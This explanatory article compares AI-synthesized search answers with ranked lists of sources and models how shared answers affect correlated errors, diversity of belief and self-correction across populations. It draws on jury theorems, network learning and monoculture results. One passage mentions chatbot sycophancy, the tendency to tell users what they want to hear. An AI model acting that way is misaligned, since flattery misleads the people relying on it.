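# One synthesized answer or a ranked list of sources: correlated errors, diversity of belief and self-correction across a population

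## Two ways of answering a search, and what it means to be wrong together

A web search engine finds pages relevant to a reader's query. For most of the web's history, it returned a ranked list of links to separate sources, ordered by estimated relevance and authority, which the reader opened and compared. Google, the largest search engine, now puts a synthesized answer, which it calls an AI Overview, above many of its lists. A language model writes this answer in response to the query, usually from several retrieved sources. Chatbots that search the web reply in much the same form. An "answer engine" is any search feature or chatbot that replies mainly with synthesized answers.

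For a single reader, the change from a ranked list to one synthesized answer mostly affects convenience and accuracy. It may also affect the population as a whole, because millions of people who ask the same question may now read the same few sentences. They may make the same mistakes, their views may become less diverse, and their mistakes may take more or less time to come to light than before. Studying one reader at a time can't settle these questions, and people disagree about them partly because they confuse different quantities.

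### One query, two formats

In a guide for website owners, Google uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which can illustrate both a synthesized answer and a ranked list of sources.

Google builds its ranked list from an index of hundreds of billions of web pages and other items. According to Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the system first estimates what the query means, so that a page can match without containing the same words. It then looks for signs of relevance, such as the query's words in a page's headings or text, and uses anonymized data on how earlier searchers interacted with the results. Its measures of quality include whether prominent websites link to the page. If pages are otherwise about equal, usability can decide between them, for example how quickly each loads on a phone. The reader's location and search history can also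 change the order. The weight given to each factor depends on the query, so freshness counts for more in a search about the news than in one for a definition.

A ranked list leaves the reader to weigh one claim against another. Suppose the first page of results for the lawn query holds a herbicide maker's product page, a university's gardening advice and a forum thread. The first recommends a spray, the second blames mowing too short, and people in the third are arguing about vinegar. The reader has to notice that these conflict, consider who wrote each one and why, and decide. The search engine has already compared whole pages by signals such as links, but Google says that its relevance systems are not designed to analyse a page's viewpoint. Different readers will weigh the claims differently, and some will stop at the first link.

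A synthesized answer starts from the same index. The model writes several related queries and runs them at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For the lawn, the queries might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing them. The ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for each query. The system reviews the contents of those pages, and the model writes a reply from them, with links to pages that support it. Having a model write from documents that a search has just found, instead of from its training alone, is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model behind AI Overviews is a customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, and it also works with the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts.

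The two formats work in much the same way until the pages have been retrieved. To produce a synthesized answer, the system then selects material from those pages and writes it up, so the model does the comparing that a reader of a ranked list would do. The model determines whether the spray or the mowing height comes first, whether the vinegar appears at all, and whether the reader learns that the sources disagreed. Readers can still follow the links and redo the comparison. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells readers to check important information in more than one place. But a reader of a ranked list has to open a source to get much of an answer, whereas opening one after reading a synthesized answer is extra work.

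### How many people see AI Overviews, and how often

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026* (May 2026) that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly active users, up from the more than 1 billion Google had reported fourteen months earlier. He said AI Mode, a separate conversational version of Google Search, had more than 1 billion. The two figures cannot be added to get a total audience because Google has not disclosed how many people use both, as EconoTimes noted in *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026). In July, Pichai told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Google had recently joined the two products into one search experience. Readers do not opt in to AI Overviews, and Google says they cannot turn the feature off, though after each search they can pick a filter that shows only links.

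A monthly user may see one AI Overview in a month or several hundred, so these figures don't show what share of queries get a synthesized answer. Three audits measured that share by sending Google large batches of queries, and their results were 13.7%, 51.5% and 67%.

The lowest figure, 13.7%, is the share of queries that returned an AI Overview in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which ran 55,393 queries from Google's own list of trending US searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026. The middle figure comes from *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which used 5,000 queries from a public collection of real users' searches in December 2025. The highest comes from *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), which ran the same 12,000 queries, drawn from nine datasets, in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, the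 share with a synthesized answer rose from 42% to 67%.

That rise shows that Google has changed its policy over time, but timing cannot explain the spread between the audits, because the latest audit found by far the lowest rate. Most of the spread comes from differences in the queries sampled. Trending searches are largely about things happening that day, and Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that AI Overviews may not appear for breaking stories, where accuracy to the minute matters. Google also tries to keep them off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and off odd queries for which the web has little good material. About half of the trending queries concerned sports. Only one in thirteen was phrased as a question, and Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview on 64.7% of questions but on only 9.5% of other queries. If half of their sample had been questions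 and those two rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 37%.

Grossman and colleagues saw the same thing within a single study. AI Overviews appeared for 8.1% of trending queries, 17.4% of product searches typed by Amazon shoppers, and 94.6% of complex questions taken from Reddit. When the researchers cut one set of questions down to keywords, the rate fell from 86.2% to 76.5%.

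So any frequency has to be quoted with its sample. The 51.5% figure is probably the closest to ordinary searching, and Grossman and colleagues treat it that way. For shared error, though, the rates for questions seem more informative than any overall average, because someone who asks how or why something happens is about to form a belief, while someone who types the name of a football club wants a score or a website. In the trending sample, "how" and "why" questions brought up a synthesized answer 84.3% and 73.4% of the time, respectively.

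### Measuring shared error

Two people are wrong together when they are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. To measure this, we can ask both people a long list of questions with known answers and record each person's results as a row of digits, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error correlation, r, is the ordinary correlation between the two rows. Researchers who study panels of AI models use this measure, including Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

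The arithmetic is simple when both people have the same error rate. Call that rate e, and let b be the share of questions on which both are wrong at once. Then

r = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

If two people each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 4% of questions, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0. If they are wrong on exactly the same questions, they are both wrong on 20% and r is 1. If they are both wrong on 12%, r is 0.5.

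"Wrong together" describes a pattern over hundreds of questions. On a single question, everyone who believed a shared answer is right or everyone is wrong, so there is nothing to correlate. The correlation also doesn't measure how often people are wrong. Two experts who each err on one question in a thousand have a correlation of 1 if it is always the same question. When questions have more than two possible answers, the rows of digits don't show whether two people who are both wrong gave the same answer. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem.

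Even among people who share no source, r is unlikely to be exactly 0, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli separated out this effect in a test of nine AI models on 1,000 language problems, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among problems of similar difficulty, as measured by how much the human labellers disagreed. This removed every other link between the models, and the average fell to 0.06, so difficulty accounted for only a small part of the correlation.

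### A thousand readers

Suppose two populations, each of 1,000 readers, answer a long series of yes-or-no questions, and every reader is right on 80% of them. Readers in the first population reach their answers independently, while those in the second all read and believe the same synthesized answer to each question.

Both populations hold about 20,000 false beliefs over 100 questions. In the first, about 200 of the 1,000 readers are wrong on each question, and the number nearly always falls between 160 and 240. In the second, all 1,000 are wrong on one question in five and nobody is wrong on the other four, which also averages 200 per question.

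If each population votes, the independent majority can be wrong only if at least 500 readers err on a question where 200 are expected to, and the chance of that is below one in 10^90. The majority in the second population is wrong on one question in five, the same as a single reader, because its readers all give the same answer. Independence also helps in small groups. The majority of three independent readers is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for three readers of the shared answer.

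The example holds accuracy fixed to isolate the effect of sharing. Real populations lie somewhere between its two extremes, because people who use a ranked list often click the same few links, and people who see a synthesized answer do not all believe it.

### The effective number of independent judgments

For the cases in between there is a standard formula, which comes from survey statistics. It starts from the fact that averaging many judgments cancels out part of their error. If N judgments all have the same variance, and are independent, the variance of their average is that variance divided by N. If instead each pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. Dividing N by this factor gives the number of fully independent judgments whose average would be just as steady:

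effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

For the 1,000 readers, each wrong on 20% of questions, it works out as follows.

| Error correlation r | Share of questions on which two given readers are both wrong | Effective number of independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.2% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 9.9 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 |

At the top of the table, a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two readers, cuts the population's effective number of independent judgments by nine-tenths. As N grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/r, so extra people eventually add almost nothing. Kohli's nine models, with their correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

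The formula is about averages, however, and does not by itself determine how a majority vote will go. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report that their ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5, but warn that the effective number does not predict the majority's accuracy. That accuracy also depends on how the errors are distributed across questions.

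Two more versions of the 1,000 readers show that populations with the same average error correlation can differ greatly in how often the majority is wrong. In the first, nobody gets the easy half of the questions wrong, and each reader has a 40% chance of error on the other half. In the second, each reader has a 60% chance of error on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because a popular myth surrounds them, and a 10% chance on the rest. Both versions have an individual error rate of 20% and an error correlation of 0.25, and so an effective number of 4. The first majority is practically never wrong, because each reader's chance of error never reaches 50%. The second is wrong on a fifth of all questions, just as if everyone had read one shared answer. Predicting how often the majority will be wrong therefore requires knowing on how many questions the chance of error exceeds 50%, which cannot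 be worked out from the average correlation.

### Correlation, diversity and correction

Error correlation applies only to questions with a right answer, and much of what people search for has none. Whether to spray a lawn or dig the weeds out by hand depends on the gardener's time and feelings about chemicals, and both methods work. If every synthesized answer recommended herbicide first, gardeners might come to use fewer methods without any of them being wrong. That would be a loss of epistemic diversity, the range of different claims, sources and methods in use across a population.

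Diversity of belief and correlation of errors often change together, but either can change without the other. When everyone gives up a false belief, fewer distinct claims remain, but that is no loss. Conversely, 1,000 readers may cite 1,000 different websites and still share an error if all the sites copied the same wrong figure from one press release, and counting sources would make those readers' beliefs look more independent than they are.

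Self-correction, the process by which a population notices a false belief and abandons it, happens over time, so a correlation computed today cannot show how long today's errors will last. In the independent population, a wrong reader who asks another reader at random will meet disagreement four times out of five. In the population with one shared answer, a wrong reader who asks around hears only agreement, so the first doubt has to come from someone outside it. However, only one text needs correcting, and the correction then reaches everyone who asks again. Which of these effects is larger depends on who checks the answer, how fast its operator acts, and whether the people who read the wrong version ask again.

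## The case that one shared answer weakens what a population knows

Many critics of AI search expect a population to know less when one synthesized answer replaces a list of sources. In their view, a population knows more than any of its members because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when people vote, average their estimates or argue. A single answer that everyone reads removes those differences. This loss can occur even when the shared answer is more accurate than the typical reader, so the critics' argument doesn't depend on language models answering badly.

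Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, made an early version of the case against Google's proposals to answer queries with language models. They imagine a tenant asking who can help them avoid eviction. Relevant web pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organizations. A ranked list shows these side by side, so the tenant starts to learn what kinds of help exist. A synthesized answer blends some of them and hides the range of sources. Shah and Bender add that an answer sounds more final than a list of places to look.

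Parts of their case are out of date. They expected models to produce phone numbers with no reliable link to a source, but answer engines now write from retrieved pages and link to them. They also held that language models do not reason at all, and current models plainly can. Their point about range still holds, because even a flawless summary of ten sources gives the reader only one text.

Shah and Bender mostly describe individual searchers. Aral and colleagues extend the worry to whole populations. They argue that using ranked lists trained people to compare sources, whereas AI search "retrains them to trust a synthesis". In their audit, synthesized answers had less varied content than traditional results in every category of query, and linked less often to little-visited websites. This shows that readers see a narrower range of material, but not that their beliefs have become more alike.

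Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats variety as a kind of capital, since a population with more ideas in circulation has more to draw on when a new problem arises. Deferring to a model reduces this variety by pulling people toward the statistical average. But Ghafouri also suggests that a model may make ideas easier to combine across fields by putting every field's knowledge into the same standard form. Variety could then fall within each field and rise overall, provided that people question and rework what they read. Pattison, Ricks and Wihbey (2025), in *How AI-Driven Search May Reshape Democracy, Economics, and Human Agency*, are more pessimistic, fearing that a "single, pre-digested verdict" will discourage people from consulting other sources and so narrow the range of views that democratic debate depends on.

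None of these works proves that a population with one shared answer ends up knowing less. The main support for that claim is a set of mathematical results about groups, and most of those results are not about search engines.

### Majority votes and the copying threshold

The oldest result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. Condorcet assumed that one option is correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking it, and that voters decide independently. Under those assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 and 99.9% of the time in a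 group of 1,001.

The argument that large groups judge well depends mainly on independence, which fails whenever voters share their evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of a courtroom in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Misleading evidence points every juror the wrong way, however carefully each one thinks. In their model, as the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that limit. Readers of one synthesized answer may be in the same position. The group can go wrong even if none of them is gullible, because they are all reasoning from the same few sentences.

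In a simpler model, a share c of a large population copies the shared answer outright, and the rest think independently and are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. When the shared answer is wrong, every copier is wrong, so the share of the population that is right is 0.8 × (1 − c). This falls below one half once c exceeds 37.5%, so the majority is then wrong whenever the shared answer is wrong, even though more than 60% of the population may still be thinking independently.

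The majority's accuracy falls suddenly as more readers copy a wrong shared answer. In a population of 1,000, the majority gets the question right about 97% of the time if 35% of readers copy the answer, but only about 2% of the time if 40% do.

If independent readers are right with probability p, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2p), so it depends on how hard the question is.

| Independent readers who are right | Share of copiers above which a wrong shared answer wins the majority |
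|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

On a question that only 55% of people would get right by themselves, the correct answer loses its majority once one person in eleven copies a wrong shared answer. People tend to look up what they don't know, so copying is probably most common on the questions where the fewest copiers can tip the result. This simple calculation ignores differences in readers' ability. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of Condorcet's theorem for voters of unequal competence who are influenced by one opinion leader. The group still finds the truth if the leader's influence stays within limits that depend on how competent the voters are.

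The threshold also shows how individuals can improve while their majority gets worse. Suppose the shared answer is right 95% of the time and 40% of readers copy it. The average reader's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, but the majority of a large population, which would almost never be wrong without copying, is now wrong on 5% of questions.

That comparison, however, overstates how reliable the population without copying would be. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are fundamentally in tension. Voters usually share news sources, schooling and rumours, so their errors are linked. We can restore independence by considering one question at a time, with all those shared influences held fixed. But on some questions the shared influences mislead, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, which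 violates the competence assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. The harm from a shared answer has to be measured against a population that was already fallible.

It also matters whether people decide by majority. They do so formally in elections and referendums, and informally when they ask around or go by what most reviews say. But each gardener decides individually how to treat a weedy lawn, and one who follows a wrong answer gets a bad result whatever the majority thinks.

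### Averages of estimates

Many questions ask for a number, and then a population can pool its knowledge by averaging. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, uses what he calls the diversity prediction theorem to explain when this works:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity.

The crowd's estimate is the average of everyone's estimates, and diversity is the average squared distance between each person's estimate and that average.

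Suppose three people estimate the distance between two towns that are 100 km apart, and they guess 80, 110 and 125 km. They are off by 20, 10 and 25, so their squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. Their mean guess is 105, so the crowd's squared error is only 25. The guesses lie 25, 5 and 20 away from that mean, and the squares of those distances average 350. Subtracting this 350 from the average individual squared error of 375 gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

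If all three instead look up the distance and read 110, the average individual squared error falls from 375 to 100. But diversity falls to zero, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 100. To do as well as the original crowd, the shared answer would have to be within 5 km of the truth, closer than any of the three individual estimates.

Critics complain that people read too much into this formula. The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* objects that Page has only rearranged a standard equation from statistics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. For example, if the same three people had guessed 70, 110 and 135, diversity would have more than doubled, from 350 to about 717, but the average individual error would have risen by the same amount. The mean would still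 be 105 and the crowd's squared error would still be 25. Spreading people's guesses further apart does not by itself make the crowd more accurate. Lowering individual error is more reliable, because the crowd's squared error can never exceed the individual average.

So the theorem cannot show that variety is worth having for its own sake. Page's slides also give a second formula, which suits the argument about search better because it describes how people come to make their estimates. For n people, the expected squared error of the average is

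B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov.

B is the average bias, the error people tend to make in the same direction. Var is the average variance of their estimates, and Cov is the average covariance, which measures how much their errors move together. With more people, the variance term shrinks toward zero, while the bias and the covariance remain. When there is no bias and everyone is equally reliable, this is the effective-number formula in another form.

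Suppose 1,000 people make unbiased estimates that are typically off by 20, a variance of 400. If their errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of their average is 0.4, but if each pair of errors has a covariance of 100, it is about 100. A shared answer that is typically off by only 5 would have an expected squared error of 25, far worse than 0.4 but much better than 100. The formula therefore supports the critics only if readers' errors were fairly unrelated before they had the shared answer.

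### Influence in a network

Voting and averaging need someone to collect everyone's opinions, but people mostly talk to each other instead. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when talk alone leads a large population to the truth.

In their model, each person starts with an independent, noisy estimate of some quantity, and the estimates are right on average. In every round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates held by those they listen to, using weights that never change. The learning is naive because people don't notice when they hear the same information again by another route. If news can travel from anyone to anyone, everybody ends up with the same estimate, except in some special networks where opinions cycle forever. This shared estimate is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and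 a person's influence is their weight in that average.

Golub and Jackson proved that, as the population grows, the final estimate converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If one person keeps 30% of the influence, then 30% of that person's initial error stays in everyone's final belief, however many other people there are. When attention is mutual and people listen equally to all their neighbours, a person's influence is their share of all the connections in the network, so the estimate fails to converge to the truth only if someone's share stays large however big the network gets.

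A source can mislead a whole population without dominating anyone's attention. In the general model, Golub and Jackson showed that a small group can keep a population from reaching the truth if everyone gives it at least some fixed share of attention, even indirectly. An answer engine could easily be such a group. Suppose each reader gives an engine a weight of 5% and spreads the other 95% evenly over all readers, while the engine never changes its answer. The gap between the average reader and the engine closes by 5% each round, so it halves in about 14 rounds, and eventually everyone believes the engine's answer. If the engine also moved 5% of the way toward its readers' average view each round, it would still have half of all the influence on the final consensus, however many readers it had.

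The model assumes that people never learn to discount a bad source and test their beliefs only against other beliefs, whereas a gardener, for example, can see whether the weeds die. It also assumes that everyone starts with an estimate of limited accuracy, which is reasonable for a person but less so for a system that has just compared dozens of pages. The model's conclusion that a population inherits the error of a dominant source still applies, but that error may be small. Golub and Jackson were fairly optimistic. They found that naive learning succeeds in a broad range of networks, whereas earlier work had suggested that it succeeds only under unrealistically strict conditions.

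*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who guess one after another, each seeing some of the earlier guesses. They are more likely to settle on a wrong answer when the network connecting them is denser. In an experiment with real people, seeing others' guesses improved accuracy twice as much in a sparse network as in a dense one.

### When readers compete for the same options

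The harms described so far arise when the shared answer is wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found another kind of harm in algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on algorithms that fail alike. They showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. This can happen without the unexpected shock people usually fear, which could hit everyone at once, as a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop.

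In the main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm either has its own staff rank the candidates or buys a ranking from a vendor. The two staffs rank independently, while the vendor sells both firms the same ranking, which is more accurate than either staff's. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

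A small case shows what can go wrong. Say there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Let that factor be 2 for a firm's own staff and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time and the staff do so 57% of the time. On average, a firm can expect to hire someone of the following value:

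| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.41 | 6.19 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then gets 6.19, less than the 6.21 it would have got if both had relied on their own staff. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time, up from 11.6%.

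The loss comes from the second hire, because with a shared ranking the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With separate rankings, it can often take its own first choice, since the two rankings often have different people at the top. In many models of ranking, the first choice of an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice of one already in use. Separate rankings also give a strong candidate another chance if one firm underrates them.

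Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap always exists under two general conditions. However accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose and that leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is the advantage of a fresh list just described. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

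This proves that the harm is possible, but its size varies a lot. It is about 0.2% of the total value in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In another of their examples, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, both firms gain by sharing it. Under one well-known model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can be better off using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate independent one.

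Search often involves the same kind of competition. People search for jobs, flats, restaurant tables and contractors, and what one person takes is no longer available to the next. If an answer engine names the same three contractors to everyone in town, those three get booked up while an equally good fourth stays idle. Products are a weaker case because a shop can usually reorder. But if all buyers try the same two lawnmowers, nobody finds out that a third is better. Kleinberg and Raghavan conclude that people who rely on the same evaluations miss "hidden gems". Research leads may be the best example, since a second team usually adds less by following the same lead than by following a different one.

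Plain facts don't become less useful when more people know them. Two neighbours can both use the right mowing height, and neither has to settle for the second-best answer. For facts, critics of a single shared answer therefore have to argue that everyone who relies on it will share its errors, and that argument weakens as the answer becomes more accurate.

### Disagreement that keeps people looking

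The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) that scientists can learn of each other's results too quickly. In his models, scientists choose between two treatments of uncertain value. Each scientist tests the treatment that currently looks better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

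If the better treatment happens to do badly in a few early trials and everyone hears about it at once, everyone drops it. Nobody tests it any more, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. When news spreads slowly, some scientists keep testing the unpopular treatment long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

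His historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s and were right. If a few more researchers had ignored the 1954 study, the answer might have come decades sooner.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They ran Zollman's kind of model over a wider range of settings and found that slow sharing helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, their studies are small, or the two options are nearly equal in value. On easier problems, well-connected groups get the right answer just as reliably, and sooner. They concluded that telling scientists to communicate less would be poor general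 advice. Most search engine queries are easy in this sense, because someone has already done the work and the evidence is plentiful.

*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates adding an AI system to a hard problem of this kind. It builds on a model by Lazer and Friedman, who found that groups whose members copy each other often do better at first and worse in the long run. In the new version, each of 100 researchers makes 20 yes-or-no choices, which represent beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depends on five of the others, so a researcher can easily get stuck with a combination that no single change would improve, even though much better ones exist.

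In each round, a researcher usually changes one choice at random to see whether it helps. A quarter of the time, the researcher instead copies the most successful colleague in their network or asks an AI "oracle". The basic oracle picks one of the ten best-performing researchers at random and passes on four of that person's 20 choices, which the asker adopts only if they help.

Groups with this oracle improved quickly and then got stuck on inferior solutions. Their members also became alike faster than members of groups without AI, and faster still when they consulted the oracle more often. O'Brien and colleagues then tried a personalized oracle, which tests all 16 combinations of the four choices and gives each asker the one that best fits the rest of their work. When members sent a quarter of their requests for help to the AI, the group with the personalized oracle did best. When they sent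 three-quarters, that group got stuck too, and the best results came from a mixed group in which only half the members could use the oracle.

The basic oracle only passes on what the group's best members already do, so its results show the effect of wider and more frequent sharing, not the effect of an AI that knows more than its users. The personalized oracle works out something new for each asker, yet heavy use still led to a worse result in the long run. The mixed group's success suggests that a population can get much of an oracle's benefit without the long-run loss, as long as some members keep searching on their own.

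## The case that a more accurate answer is worth the correlation

Defenders of synthesized answers argue that most people who type a question into a search engine want something that has a right answer, such as how long to cook rice. Few want to judge between ten websites, and many would do it badly or stop at the first link. If a synthesized answer is right more often than these people would be on their own, giving it to everyone leaves more of them with true beliefs, and their agreement is no loss because they agree on the truth.

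### From a list of sources to an expert's reply

Before AI Overviews existed, four Google researchers argued in *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) that people with a question would like to consult an expert but settle for a search engine. A ranked list suits someone looking for a particular website or shop. But someone with a question gets a selection of possible answers and has to work out the answer from them, which the researchers call a "rather significant cognitive burden".

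Metzler and colleagues give the example of a query about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns relevant pages with short extracts, and a language model of that time returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of its sources. They wanted a system that would write one coherent answer in plain language, drawing on authoritative sources and giving a reference for each claim, as a good Wikipedia entry does. It would also present the evidence on both sides fairly, so a single text could include more than one point of view. A good answer about red wine might make a disagreement easier to see than a list does, since a reader who opens only one link may never learn that there is a dispute.

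Their technical plan was more radical than what Google built, because they wanted to replace the search index with a single model. The weaker part of their case is the claim that comparing sources is hard work. The claim is plausible, but they did not measure how badly people do it.

Google has made similar points publicly. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that people are happier with AI in search and search more than before. She says some want only a quick fact, such as the date of the next full moon, while others still click through to read more. Google (2024) had earlier reported that in its tests AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it already showed above some lists of results. After a Munich court held the company responsible for false statements in AI Overviews,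 a spokesperson said the "overwhelming majority" of responses are accurate, according to Android Authority's *A court just held Google responsible for AI Overviews errors*.

Reader satisfaction is poor evidence here, since readers may be just as pleased with a wrong answer they believe. Evidence that synthesized answers are as accurate as featured snippets also doesn't show that readers are right more often than they would be with a list.

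### Drawing the public toward expert opinion

Some writers claim more broadly that language models will bring whole populations closer to what experts believe. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." Matthews distinguishes media that make people's views of reality diverge, such as the printing press and social media, from media that make them converge, such as American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. He puts language models in the second group because, until a user gives them context, they reply in much the same way to everyone. When people on X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about a video of a fatal shooting by an immigration agent, its reply displeased many conservatives, and Matthews found that rival chatbots gave similar replies.

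John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tested this idea using tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. He found that all the most widely used chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate ones closer to expert opinion, though not all toward the same point. Grok, for instance, steers conversations toward the centre-right.

An experiment with real users gives only partial support. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations between people and language models about 65 policy questions. The conversations changed people's beliefs, and different models had very similar effects, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. Beliefs across a population can shift in one direction without the two groups moving closer together. The partisan gap does narrow in deliberative polls, where citizens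 discuss an issue after reading balanced material.

Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, doubt that the moderating effect will last. They point out that a free product funded by advertising makes money by holding people's attention. Matthews also has doubts, mainly about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

He also admits that convergence has a drawback. In 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on air. People may lose nothing by agreeing on the truth, but the same pressure also produces agreement when the experts or the broadcasters are mistaken.

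### Fewer people wrong on an average question

The strongest argument for the shared answer is arithmetical. Suppose the 1,000 readers from before are each right on 80% of questions when they judge independently, while the shared answer is right on 91%. The 80% is an assumption, but the 91% comes from a test of AI Overviews that the company Oumi ran for The New York Times in February 2026. Ortiz reports the figure in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* and notes that Google disputes the test's methods.

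On an average question, 200 of the 1,000 independent readers are wrong. If everyone believes the shared answer instead, all 1,000 are wrong on nine questions in a hundred and nobody is wrong on the rest, an average of 90 wrong readers per question. If each mistake costs the person who makes it £10, the expected cost per question falls from £2,000 to £900.

Correlation doesn't affect the expected number of people who are wrong, which is the sum of each person's chance of being wrong. Each reader who gives up their own judgment for the shared answer lowers that number by 0.11, however many others do the same. So where the total harm is the sum of the harm to each person, the more accurate source is better, regardless of the effective number of independent judgments.

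This assumes that an average mistake does the same harm under both arrangements. The shared answer loses its advantage if its mistakes are more than about 2.2 times as harmful (200 divided by 90). Some of its mistakes are also ones that readers would rarely make. In 2024, an AI Overview repeated advice from a satirical article on how many rocks to eat. Google explained that almost no other pages addressed the question. A person who opened the article would probably have realized it was satire.

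### When harm is not proportional to the number of people wrong

Let H(k) be the total harm when k of the 1,000 readers are wrong. Independent readers produce a harm of very nearly H(200) on every question, because the number of them who are wrong hardly varies. The shared answer produces H(1,000) on 9% of questions and nothing on the rest, so its expected harm is 0.09 × H(1,000). It is therefore the worse of the two whenever

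H(1,000) > 11.1 × H(200).

The shared answer is worse if making five times as many people wrong does more than about eleven times the harm. If harm adds up person by person, it grows only fivefold. If it grows with the square of the number of people who are wrong, it grows 25-fold, and the shared answer, at 91% accuracy, does more than twice as much harm on average as the readers' own answers at 80%.

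Harm often grows this fast when people draw on something with limited capacity. Suppose a wrong answer about a symptom sends people to a hospital that can handle 300 needless visits. The independent readers make about 200, so the hospital copes. The shared answer usually sends nobody, but 9% of the time it sends all 1,000, which is more than the hospital can handle. Bank runs and shortages work the same way. A bank with enough cash for 300 sudden withdrawals can pay 200 worried customers but not 1,000, so a false report that it is failing will make it fail if all 1,000 act on it.

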